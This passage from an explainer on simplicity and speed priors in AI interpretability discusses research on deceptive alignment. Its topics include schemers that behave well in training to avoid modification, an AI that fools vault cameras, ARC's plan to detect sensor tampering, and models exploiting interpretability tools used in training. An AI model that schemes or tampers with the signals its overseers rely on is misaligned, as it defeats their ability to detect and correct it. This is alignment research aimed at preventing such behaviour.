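| Shortest explanation of success | Every working reporter has to use the model's concept | The imitator can match the training answers without the concept |

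### Speed and deception

The human imitator gives false answers because it copies people's beliefs, but it has no plan of its own. Researchers also worry about deceptive alignment, or scheming, in which a model has a goal other than the intended one and behaves well during training to avoid being changed.

Hubinger describes an argument that a speed prior would make deceptive models less likely. An honest model only has to work out how to do the task, while a deceptive model also has to work out that doing the task serves its real goal. But a deceptive model with a memory could work this out once and store the conclusion. A model might also run its own search for a good method, and the quickest search tends to find methods that are simple to specify rather than fast. A speed prior over models could then end up closer to a simplicity prior over the methods they use. As with the reporters,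 the prior also has to include a penalty on length, which may favour the deceptive model.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) is more optimistic about combining the two penalties. The post compares three simplified programs:

| Program | What it stores | What it does each time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal close to the training objective | Pursues that goal |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal | Works out that it should pursue the training objective for now |
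| Fast deceptive | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | Runs the test, then pursues one of the goals |

The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so no combination of the two penalties favours it. The simple deceptive program is slower than the honest one but may be shorter. The post suggests that storing a fact usually incurs a smaller penalty than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several candidates, but describes this as a vague intuition. To favour the honest program, developers could start with very little thinking time per action and increase it only until the model performs well. The post warns that this stops working if a model can carry memories from one episode to the next.

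A commenter thought that a competent planner could work out the training objective in almost no time, which would remove most of the honest program's advantage. Another described an AI that guards diamonds, learns that people judge it by what the cameras show, and fools the cameras if it gets the chance. The commenter could not think of a speed prior that would prevent this. The post's author agreed that the argument about deceptive alignment did not cover this case, because such an AI isn't secretly pursuing another goal.

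In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith tries to estimate the speed disadvantage and simplicity advantage of scheming. Scheming takes extra reasoning, such as deciding to do well in training and checking whether it is time to act. If this takes 10 of the 10,000 sequential steps available to a model, it uses 0.1% of them. But a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including one that is simpler to specify. Carlsmith estimates that in a model with 2^50 concepts, pointing to a simpler one might save at most 50 parameters out of a trillion. He therefore thinks the speed disadvantage is probably larger than the simplicity advantage, although both could be too small to affect the result of training.

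This conclusion depends on comparing the differences in parameters and running time as percentages. Kt counts each doubling of the running time as one bit, so a 0.1% increase adds only about 0.0014 bits. If each parameter counts as one bit, the simpler goal saves up to 50 bits, so Kt would favour the schemer. The penalty for each doubling would have to be about 35,000 times as large to reverse this.

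A penalty that strong could make models worse at their tasks. Hubinger gave the example of a model that learns to simulate spheres bouncing in a box. If most collisions in training are between near neighbours, a speed prior favours a model that checks only neighbours for collisions, and its simulation fails once the spheres mix. More varied training data could prevent this. Hubinger thought that a bias towards speed would probably make models safer but might make them less competitive.

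### ARC's plan to find explanations during training

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) uses explanations without requiring them to be short. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three steps: defining heuristic explanations precisely, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a new instance of a behaviour happens for the reason the explanation gives.

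For example, a model may often predict that a smiling face will appear on camera, normally because it represents a person in front of the camera and predicts how light will reflect off them. If it predicts a face because someone is going to tamper with the camera, the usual explanation doesn't account for the prediction. In the vault, a plan that makes the diamond appear on video for an unusual reason would be a warning sign.

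ARC hopes to find the explanation while training the model. If the explanation has no more parameters than the model, a random search for it should take no longer than a random search for the model. The same argument works for a search that improves the model through small random changes, if each change to the model requires no larger a change to the explanation.

An explanation can be longer than what it explains. The rules of the Game of Life take about 200 bits, while the explanation for a correlation between cells might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC points out that such a pattern can only cause a noticeable correlation if it often arises by chance, so a search that examines about as many random cells as the model simulates should find the pattern. ARC conjectures that finding an explanation never takes much more work than finding and running the model. When ARC published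 the plan, it had no strong argument for this in the worst case, but also no clear counterexample.

A related conjecture is that we can efficiently learn to distinguish actions that protect people from actions that only make them look safe. If this is false, even perfect labels would not be enough to train a truthful reporter. ARC says it would then be wrong to talk about "eliciting" knowledge, because in a sense the model doesn't know it is tampering with the sensors.

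### Where can an explanation stop?

A researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 has published several objections to the plan. The most serious is that some facts have no explanation inside a network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to include this as a brute fact. But if the search can also include "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as a brute fact, the explanation will not reveal whether the model is deceptive.

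Always looking for deeper explanations doesn't work either. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning a theory that connects them. Deriving both facts from gravity would make the explanation better by most standards, but the search could use up its compute on physics the model hasn't learned.

Explanations in terms of goals are convenient but risky. We can explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that its staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. Similarly, we could explain why the camera shows a diamond by saying that the AI is competent and that its goal is to make the camera show one. This explanation fits equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the camera. It is also very short, so a preference for short explanations would make this problem worse.

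One reply is that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. It produces networks that store some facts directly and derive others from more general knowledge, without anyone deciding which facts to store. With the right measure of quality, a search for explanations might accept as brute facts only those that the model stores directly. A deceptive model's good behaviour would not count as a brute fact, because it results from the model's reasoning about its goals. A sceptic answered that training only has to find what improves the model's performance, whereas the search for explanations would also have to find scheming that doesn't affect performance, without spending its budget on other irrelevant details.

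In 2026 a member of ARC replied that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation and to accept brute facts only about the data. For example, one should be able to calculate from a chess model's structure how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning against a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing a number of games.

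ARC would look for the simplest possible facts about the data. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC would therefore look for simpler facts from which it could derive the model's behaviour. This reply relies on a simplicity prior over facts about the data, not over reporters.

ARC has not yet tested this part of the plan and would first have to explain networks in settings that involve only computation. According to the former researcher, people at ARC usually gave the ambitious version of the plan a 10–20% chance of success.

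### Explanation length as a training target

None of the works in this section reports an experiment that trains reporters by selecting for short explanations. Friedl and colleagues, whose results are also theoretical, suggest testing methods on models with hidden knowledge. If researchers plant that knowledge themselves, they can check whether a reporter reveals it in cases where people would be wrong.

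A simple version of the training loss would be

errors in the training answers + λ × length of the explanation,

where λ is the weight given to length. Without λ, nothing would favour one reporter over another that fits equally well. If λ is too large, the best reporter may be one that always answers "yes", because its behaviour is so easy to explain.

No general method can find the shortest explanation, so training would have to use the shortest one a search had found. Training could then reduce the loss as intended, by making the network easier to explain. But it could also reduce the loss by producing a network for which the search accepts a short and misleading explanation, or by moving complexity into something the measure leaves out, as with the dictionary of an SAE.

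*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* discusses this risk for any interpretability tool used in a training loss. In the ambitious version, the tool is so good that training can't exploit its flaws. In the less ambitious version, training can exploit them, but this is hard enough that training favours honest models anyway.

Nanda doubted that a tool would remain reliable under this pressure and preferred to check models with it after training. Ordinary training gives a model no feedback on how its internal values represent its reasoning, so even a model whose outputs hide its deception perfectly might be easy to catch by examining its internals. Training on the tool's results would provide that feedback. Others thought the tool would be more useful during training. A model might have to develop crude forms of deception before sophisticated ones, and training with even an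 imperfect tool could penalise the crude forms. One commenter argued that an audit only lets developers reject a deceptive model, while including the tool in the training loss could prevent the deception.

Another possible use on the list is checking an explanation to see whether the model contains a simulation of a human. This does not require training on the explanation's length, so it avoids the problem of training against the tool. But it works only if the explanation includes the simulation, and the shortest explanation may leave it out.

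Suppose a reporter answers honestly except in one case in a million, when it says what people would believe. Over a million cases, an explanation that omits how the exception arises leaves only about 21 bits unexplained. Including the mechanism shortens the total only if describing it takes fewer than 21 bits, or about three characters of text. If the exception never occurs in training, omitting it leaves nothing unexplained, and the shortest explanation will describe the reporter as honest.

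## How should one choose between explanations that fit equally well?

Whether an explanation should mention a reporter's rare lapses depends on how many answers it has to cover. We can calculate this with MDL's two-part code, which adds the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections it needs. But two explanations with the same total length can still give conflicting accounts of how a network works.

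### A score for three explanations

Suppose a network has given 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, half of them "yes", and we have three explanations of them. One is a lookup table, which takes 1,000 bits and needs no corrections. Another is a rule that takes 60 bits to write down and gets 5% of the outputs wrong. The last is a 200-bit rule that gets 1% wrong. Correcting a rule with error rate e takes an average of

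−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per output, which is 0.286 bits at 5% and 0.081 bits at 1%. This assumes that both sides already know the error rate. Stating the number of errors would add six or seven bits to each rule's total.

| Explanation | Total for 200 outputs | Total for 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 200 | 1,000 |
| 60-bit rule, 5% errors | 117 | 346 |
| 200-bit rule, 1% errors | 216 | 281 |

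The 200-bit rule has the lowest total for 1,000 outputs, but for 200 outputs its total is higher than the table's. The table is best for up to 84 outputs, the 60-bit rule from 85 to 680, and the 200-bit rule from 681 on. A longer rule is better only when there are enough outputs for the corrections it saves to outweigh its extra length.

This is a problem because we can run a network on as many inputs as we like. Suppose the network's weights take a million bits to list. The list makes no errors, so its total is lower than the 200-bit rule's once there are more than about 12.4 million outputs. With enough outputs, the most accurate explanation gets the best score, however long it is. So someone has to decide beforehand which behaviour the explanation is for. Setting a required accuracy first, as Gauderis and colleagues do, also avoids the problem.

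The length of a rule also depends on how precisely we write its numbers, and Yang and colleagues point out that this choice affects the balance between the two terms. Suppose the 60-bit rule contains a ten-bit threshold, and rounding it to five bits raises the error rate from 5% to 5.2%. Rounding saves five bits, but correcting the extra errors over 1,000 outputs takes 8.4 bits, so it isn't worth it. With only 200 outputs, the extra corrections take 1.7 bits, so rounding makes the total shorter.

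### Adding the time it takes to use an explanation

An explanation that takes years to apply may be of little use, so we could also add a penalty for time. Suppose computing one output takes 10 steps with the lookup table, 100 steps with the 60-bit rule and 100,000 steps with the 200-bit rule. A logarithmic penalty, as in Kt, adds one bit for each doubling of the time. A linear penalty might add one bit for every 1,000 steps.

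| Explanation | No penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000 | 1,003 | 1,000 |
| 60-bit rule | 346 | 353 | 346 |
| 200-bit rule | 281 | 297 | 381 |

The logarithmic penalty doesn't change the ranking. The 60-bit rule would overtake the 200-bit rule only if the 200-bit rule took more than 10^19 times as long. Under the linear penalty, the 60-bit rule comes first if each step adds between about 1/1,500 of a bit and about 7.3 bits. If each step adds more than that, the lookup table comes first.

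If we count the time for all 1,000 outputs instead of one, the logarithmic penalty grows by the same ten bits for every rule, so the ranking doesn't change. The linear penalty becomes 1,000 times as large, which raises the 200-bit rule's total to about 100,000 bits.

### Two algorithms with the same outputs

Suppose another 200-bit rule gives exactly the same outputs as the first by different steps. Its total is also 281 bits, so we cannot use the score to determine which rule the network follows.

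The sum network and the difference network from the first section are a small example of this. On the input (1, 0), even their hidden units agree, with a = 1 and b = 0 in both. But if we force b to be 1, the sum network outputs 1 − 2 = −1, while someone who thought it was the difference network would expect 1 + 1 = 2. This single intervention is enough to reject their explanation, which we couldn't do by checking ordinary outputs, however many we checked.

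The data used to compute the score should therefore include the results of changing something inside the network, as in the tests for parameter decomposition. Suppose we add 1,000 interventions, each with a yes-or-no outcome. If one rule mispredicts 1% of the outcomes and the other does no better than a coin toss, the first rule's total becomes 362 bits and the second's becomes 1,281 bits.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* calculates how much evidence an experiment can provide about a network's mechanism. Let D* be the information per trial that separates the network from the most similar network for which a claim is false. Any test that is sure to confirm the claim, and that confirms false claims with probability at most α, needs an average of at least

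ln(1/α) / D*

trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. The paper gives an example with two systems of four noisy units each. In one, the units feed back into each other, and in the other they form a chain. Someone who sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay gets no evidence about which system it is, because the output probabilities are identical. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about four trials.

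Recordings can also be insufficient to choose between explanations. In one family of networks, two unrecorded units affect the recorded ones only through the product of their reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 then give the same data as 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by directly setting one of the unrecorded units.

The type of intervention matters too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that a small language model seemed to use when naming capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect either. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so they don't seem to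 carry information about any particular city, though zeroing alone could easily have suggested that they do.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense. They trained networks to compute logic functions such as exclusive-or. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

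They tried two common strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then interpret its parts. They tested every circuit in the network, and 85 of them computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each unit as a logic gate by treating a low range of its activations as 0 and a high range as 1. An interpretation counted only if each gate's value followed from the values of the gates before it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

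The difference network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its output could be "a or b" or "exactly one of a and b", because units a and b are never both 1 on any of the four inputs. To distinguish these interpretations, we would have to force both units to be 1. The output would then be 2, which fits "a or b" better.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms that build exclusive-or from simpler gates, and searched for groups of units that could represent the intermediate gates. They tested each group with interchange interventions, replacing its activations with those from another input and checking that the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 placements that passed every test, with at least one for each algorithm, so even perfect results under interventions did not identify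 which algorithm the network used.

When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians leave out networks for which the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, though beyond four functions the number barely fell further.

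The counts overstate the disagreement, because the same algorithm in two different places counts as two incompatible explanations. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only in connections that hardly matter. But two different algorithms passed, and that disagreement is harder to dismiss.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much here. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation, and they question whether a single extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. In the main example, specifying one more of the six hidden units takes about 2.6 bits, so a simplicity prior would favour the smaller circuit by only six to one. Méloux and colleagues also consider the more pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or control the network.

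### Does this happen in language models?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a task has several faithful circuits with little overlap, so having several equally good explanations is not peculiar to tiny networks. This is mostly because there are far more subsets of connections than distinguishable scores. Suppose 30 connections each add something to a score, and the total is always between 0 and 100. There are about a billion subsets of these connections but only about 100,000 different scores to three decimal places, so more than 10,000 subsets must share some score. If the network's answer doesn't depend on differences smaller than that, all of these subsets give the same answer.

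Yavuz found alternative explanations in three language models with between one and two billion weights. He tested the models on questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to answer "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King*, a model first has to identify the main character, Simba. Twelve neurons per question were usually enough to change the answer to the intermediate one, in this case from "Scar" to "Simba". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases in which the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This was more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz noticed the pattern only after looking at the data.

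Different circuits may still be parts of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five language models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, yet they worked about as well on tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search seems to pick one of many interchangeable subsets each time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found the opposite for its own circuits, which were not interchangeable in functional tests. A difference in structure therefore doesn't prove a difference in mechanism, but researchers can't assume it is harmless.

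The search is also unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes in the data or the settings led to very different circuits. They recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the results overlap. For instance, if two circuits have 100 connections each and share 50, the overlap is 50 out of 150 distinct connections, or a third.

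### Counting the translation

To run an interchange intervention, researchers need a map between the network's activations and the variables of the proposed algorithm. They usually allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm so that the two match perfectly, even under interventions.

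One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so the activations still contain all the information about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore calculate the algorithm's variables from them, even if the network never does.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The models could not do the task, but complicated maps matched them to an algorithm for it on 100% of the interventions. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match.

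This suggests that the score should include the length of the map. If the algorithm takes 60 bits, a linear map from 768 activations to one variable might add 6,144 bits at eight bits per number. A map that is itself a network with a million weights would add eight million bits. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. The two-part code does balance the two, but the balance depends on the language used to write the map.

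### How much depends on the language?

For 1,000 outputs, the 200-bit rule scores about 65 bits better than the 60-bit rule. Under a simplicity prior, this difference gives odds of more than 10^19 to 1 in favor of the 200-bit rule. But at seven bits per letter, ten more letters add 70 bits, so the ranking would reverse in a language where one term in the 200-bit rule is ten letters longer.

The same effect appears in the language that explained modular multiplication, which orders numbers by their exponents. Suppose a network outputs "yes" for the numbers from 1 to 112 that are even powers of 3 modulo 113. These 56 numbers are also the remainders of the square numbers. A table of the outputs takes 112 bits, while a line of Python that generates the 56 numbers takes about 210 bits, so someone who uses Python would prefer the table. In the language of exponents, the rule is "every second number",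 which is much shorter than the table.

With a larger modulus, the same explanation is shorter in both languages. For a prime near a million, the table takes about a million bits, while the line of Python grows by only a few digits. The invariance theorem covers this case, because translating between languages adds the same length however much data there is. Shaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for two-part codes that has the same kind of constant. We can use these results to choose between two explanations only if their total lengths differ by more than such constants.

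For explanations in English, the constants could be enormous. A commenter on an AI alignment forum gave an example, with invented numbers, of a model with 100 billion weights and a loss of 2 nats per token. On average, that is about as uncertain as choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. In the example, a 300 KB manual that people can understand explains the model's performance up to a loss of 2.5 nats, which corresponds to 12.2 tokens. The commenter proposed that claims about simplicity are about how many bits such a manual takes for a human reader, but called the idea half-baked.

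The manual is 2.4 million bits long, while the weights take up 1.6 trillion bits, at 16 bits per weight. Encoding text with the manual instead of the model takes an extra 0.5 nats, or about 0.72 bits, per token. The total length of the manual plus the text encoded with it is therefore less than that of the weights plus their encoded text until the text reaches about 2.2 trillion tokens.

However, the 2.4 million bits don't include what the reader already knows. To compare the manual with the weights, we would have to write both in the same programming language, and the manual's version would have to include a program that understands English. Language models are the best such programs we have. One with a billion weights takes 16 billion bits, which is more than 6,000 times as long as the manual. A shorter program may exist, but nobody has written one. So we can't use the invariance theorem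 to determine whether a manual of 200 KB is really simpler than one of 300 KB, or only relies more on what its readers know.

The commenter also expected the manual to get longer if the network uses concepts that people find unnatural. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is more pessimistic, arguing that an explanation of less than a kilobyte is unlikely to capture terabytes of weights, because if it did, the model could probably be far smaller. This is a good argument against a one-paragraph account of everything a model does. It is weaker against a 300 KB manual that leaves part of the performance unexplained, and it doesn't apply to a short explanation of one property.

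### Simplicity among other virtues

Philosophers of science have long used criteria besides simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* collects them in its Explanatory Virtues Framework, which draws on four accounts of what makes a scientific explanation good. In this framework, a virtue is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true.

The framework distinguishes three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation assumes to exist, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a computation trace can have low Kolmogorov complexity without being concise.

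Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data it was built on, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to later data. If the two rules in the first example keep their error rates on later data, encoding each new output takes 0.081 bits with the 200-bit rule and 0.286 bits with the 60-bit rule. With the lookup table it takes a full bit, because the table has no entry for a new output.

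Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects separate observations. Suppose two outputs of a network always agree, and each is "yes" half the time. If we treat them as independent coin tosses, each pair that occurs has a probability of one quarter. If we explain both by the same hidden unit, the probability is one half. The second explanation gains one bit per pair, although the two explanations predict each output equally well on its own.

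Co-explanation alone is not enough. Conspiracy theories often connect many facts, including some that the official account leaves unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* attributes their weakness mainly to a lack of simplicity, because they need many extra assumptions to deal with contrary evidence.

An explanation should also be hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter while her daughter is in the underworld, but any other goddess with any other sorrow would have done as well. The explanation from the tilt of the Earth's axis allows no such substitutions, and it correctly predicts that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere. The framework calls an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit increases

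log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k is a measure of complexity. If k is description length in bits and the logarithm has base 2, this is the two-part score with its sign reversed. For example, we could add an exception to the 60-bit rule to correct one of its errors. Specifying one of the 1,000 outputs takes about ten bits, but the correction saves only about four, so the edit makes the explanation worse.

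Under the framework, valid explanations must be falsifiable and give a causal mechanism, and the most important virtues for choosing between them are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A computation trace lacks all three virtues. It is easy to vary because small changes to a single weight usually make no difference to the network's performance.

*Evaluating Explanations* also compares interpretability methods. It finds compact proofs, like those for the max-of-K networks, promising because they take account of many of the virtues. Research on circuits tends to treat each circuit separately, so it does poorly on co-explanation and unification. Few methods look for general laws about neural networks.

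The framework gives no weights for combining the virtues, and researchers with different purposes may trade them off differently. Counting virtues would not work because some overlap. For instance, the logarithm of accuracy is by definition the sum of co-explanation and another virtue, descriptiveness, so a count would include the same evidence twice.

A LessWrong post, *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable*, suggests a looser rule, which is to have a soft bias towards simplicity and trust more complex solutions less. But it says validation is what really matters. People trust AlphaFold, a complex system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because they can compare its predictions with measurements. For the most important questions about AI models, there is often nothing to compare an explanation with, so the post uses complexity as a substitute for validation.

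### Do people prefer simpler explanations?

*Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop poster by Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, tested this with a different type of explanation, which assigns a weight to each word in a sentence according to how much it influenced a language model's decision. The poster measured simplicity by the entropy of the weights, with lower entropy meaning a simpler explanation. The entropy is zero if all the weight is on one word and 2.32 bits if the weight is spread evenly over five words.

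Three annotators compared pairs of explanations from 24 models for sentences from film reviews. For each pair, they chose which explanation used fewer words, which better emphasised the words they would have looked at themselves, and which was easier to understand.

| Choice | Agreement between annotators (correlation) | Correlation with choosing the simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer words | 0.84 to 0.92 | – |
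| The right words | 0.21 to 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Easier to make sense of | 0.23 to 0.32 | 0.27 |

The annotators largely agreed on which explanation was simpler but agreed much less on which one made sense. The preference for simplicity was moderate. With only three annotators, the exact figures aren't very reliable.

In other tests, simpler explanations tended to be closer to the words that people had marked as reasons for a label. However, Sinha and colleagues also found significant correlations when they replaced those words with random ones, so part of the match may come from the measure itself. On all four datasets they tried, the best-performing models had more complex explanations than the worst. They advise against optimising explanations for simplicity.

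The study suggests that people can recognise a simple explanation more reliably than a good one. It can't show how people would judge two circuits, because word weights don't describe a mechanism and their entropy isn't a description length.

### What to report along with an explanation

Anyone who claims that an explanation is simpler than its rivals should state what it describes, such as the network's outputs, activations or weights, or the reason for some property. They should also state which language it is written in and what its length leaves out, such as a dictionary, a map or the reader's background knowledge. If two explanations differ by fewer bits than a reasonable change of language would add, length is no reason to prefer either.

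A claim that one explanation is best needs to specify the inputs and interventions it covers, because the best explanation of 200 outputs may not be the best explanation of 1,000. If several explanations pass the same tests, researchers can report all of them and identify the parts they share. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

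The last item is the amount of computation needed to find the explanation, use it and check it. For a proof about the max-of-K networks, one could report the accuracy it guarantees and the number of arithmetic operations it takes, so that a reader can compare these figures directly with those for brute force.

One can sometimes estimate in advance how many interventions a check will take. *Same behavior, different mechanism* registered 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, along with the expected number of interventions for each. The experiments confirmed 220 of the claims, and 89% of the intervention counts were within the predicted range.
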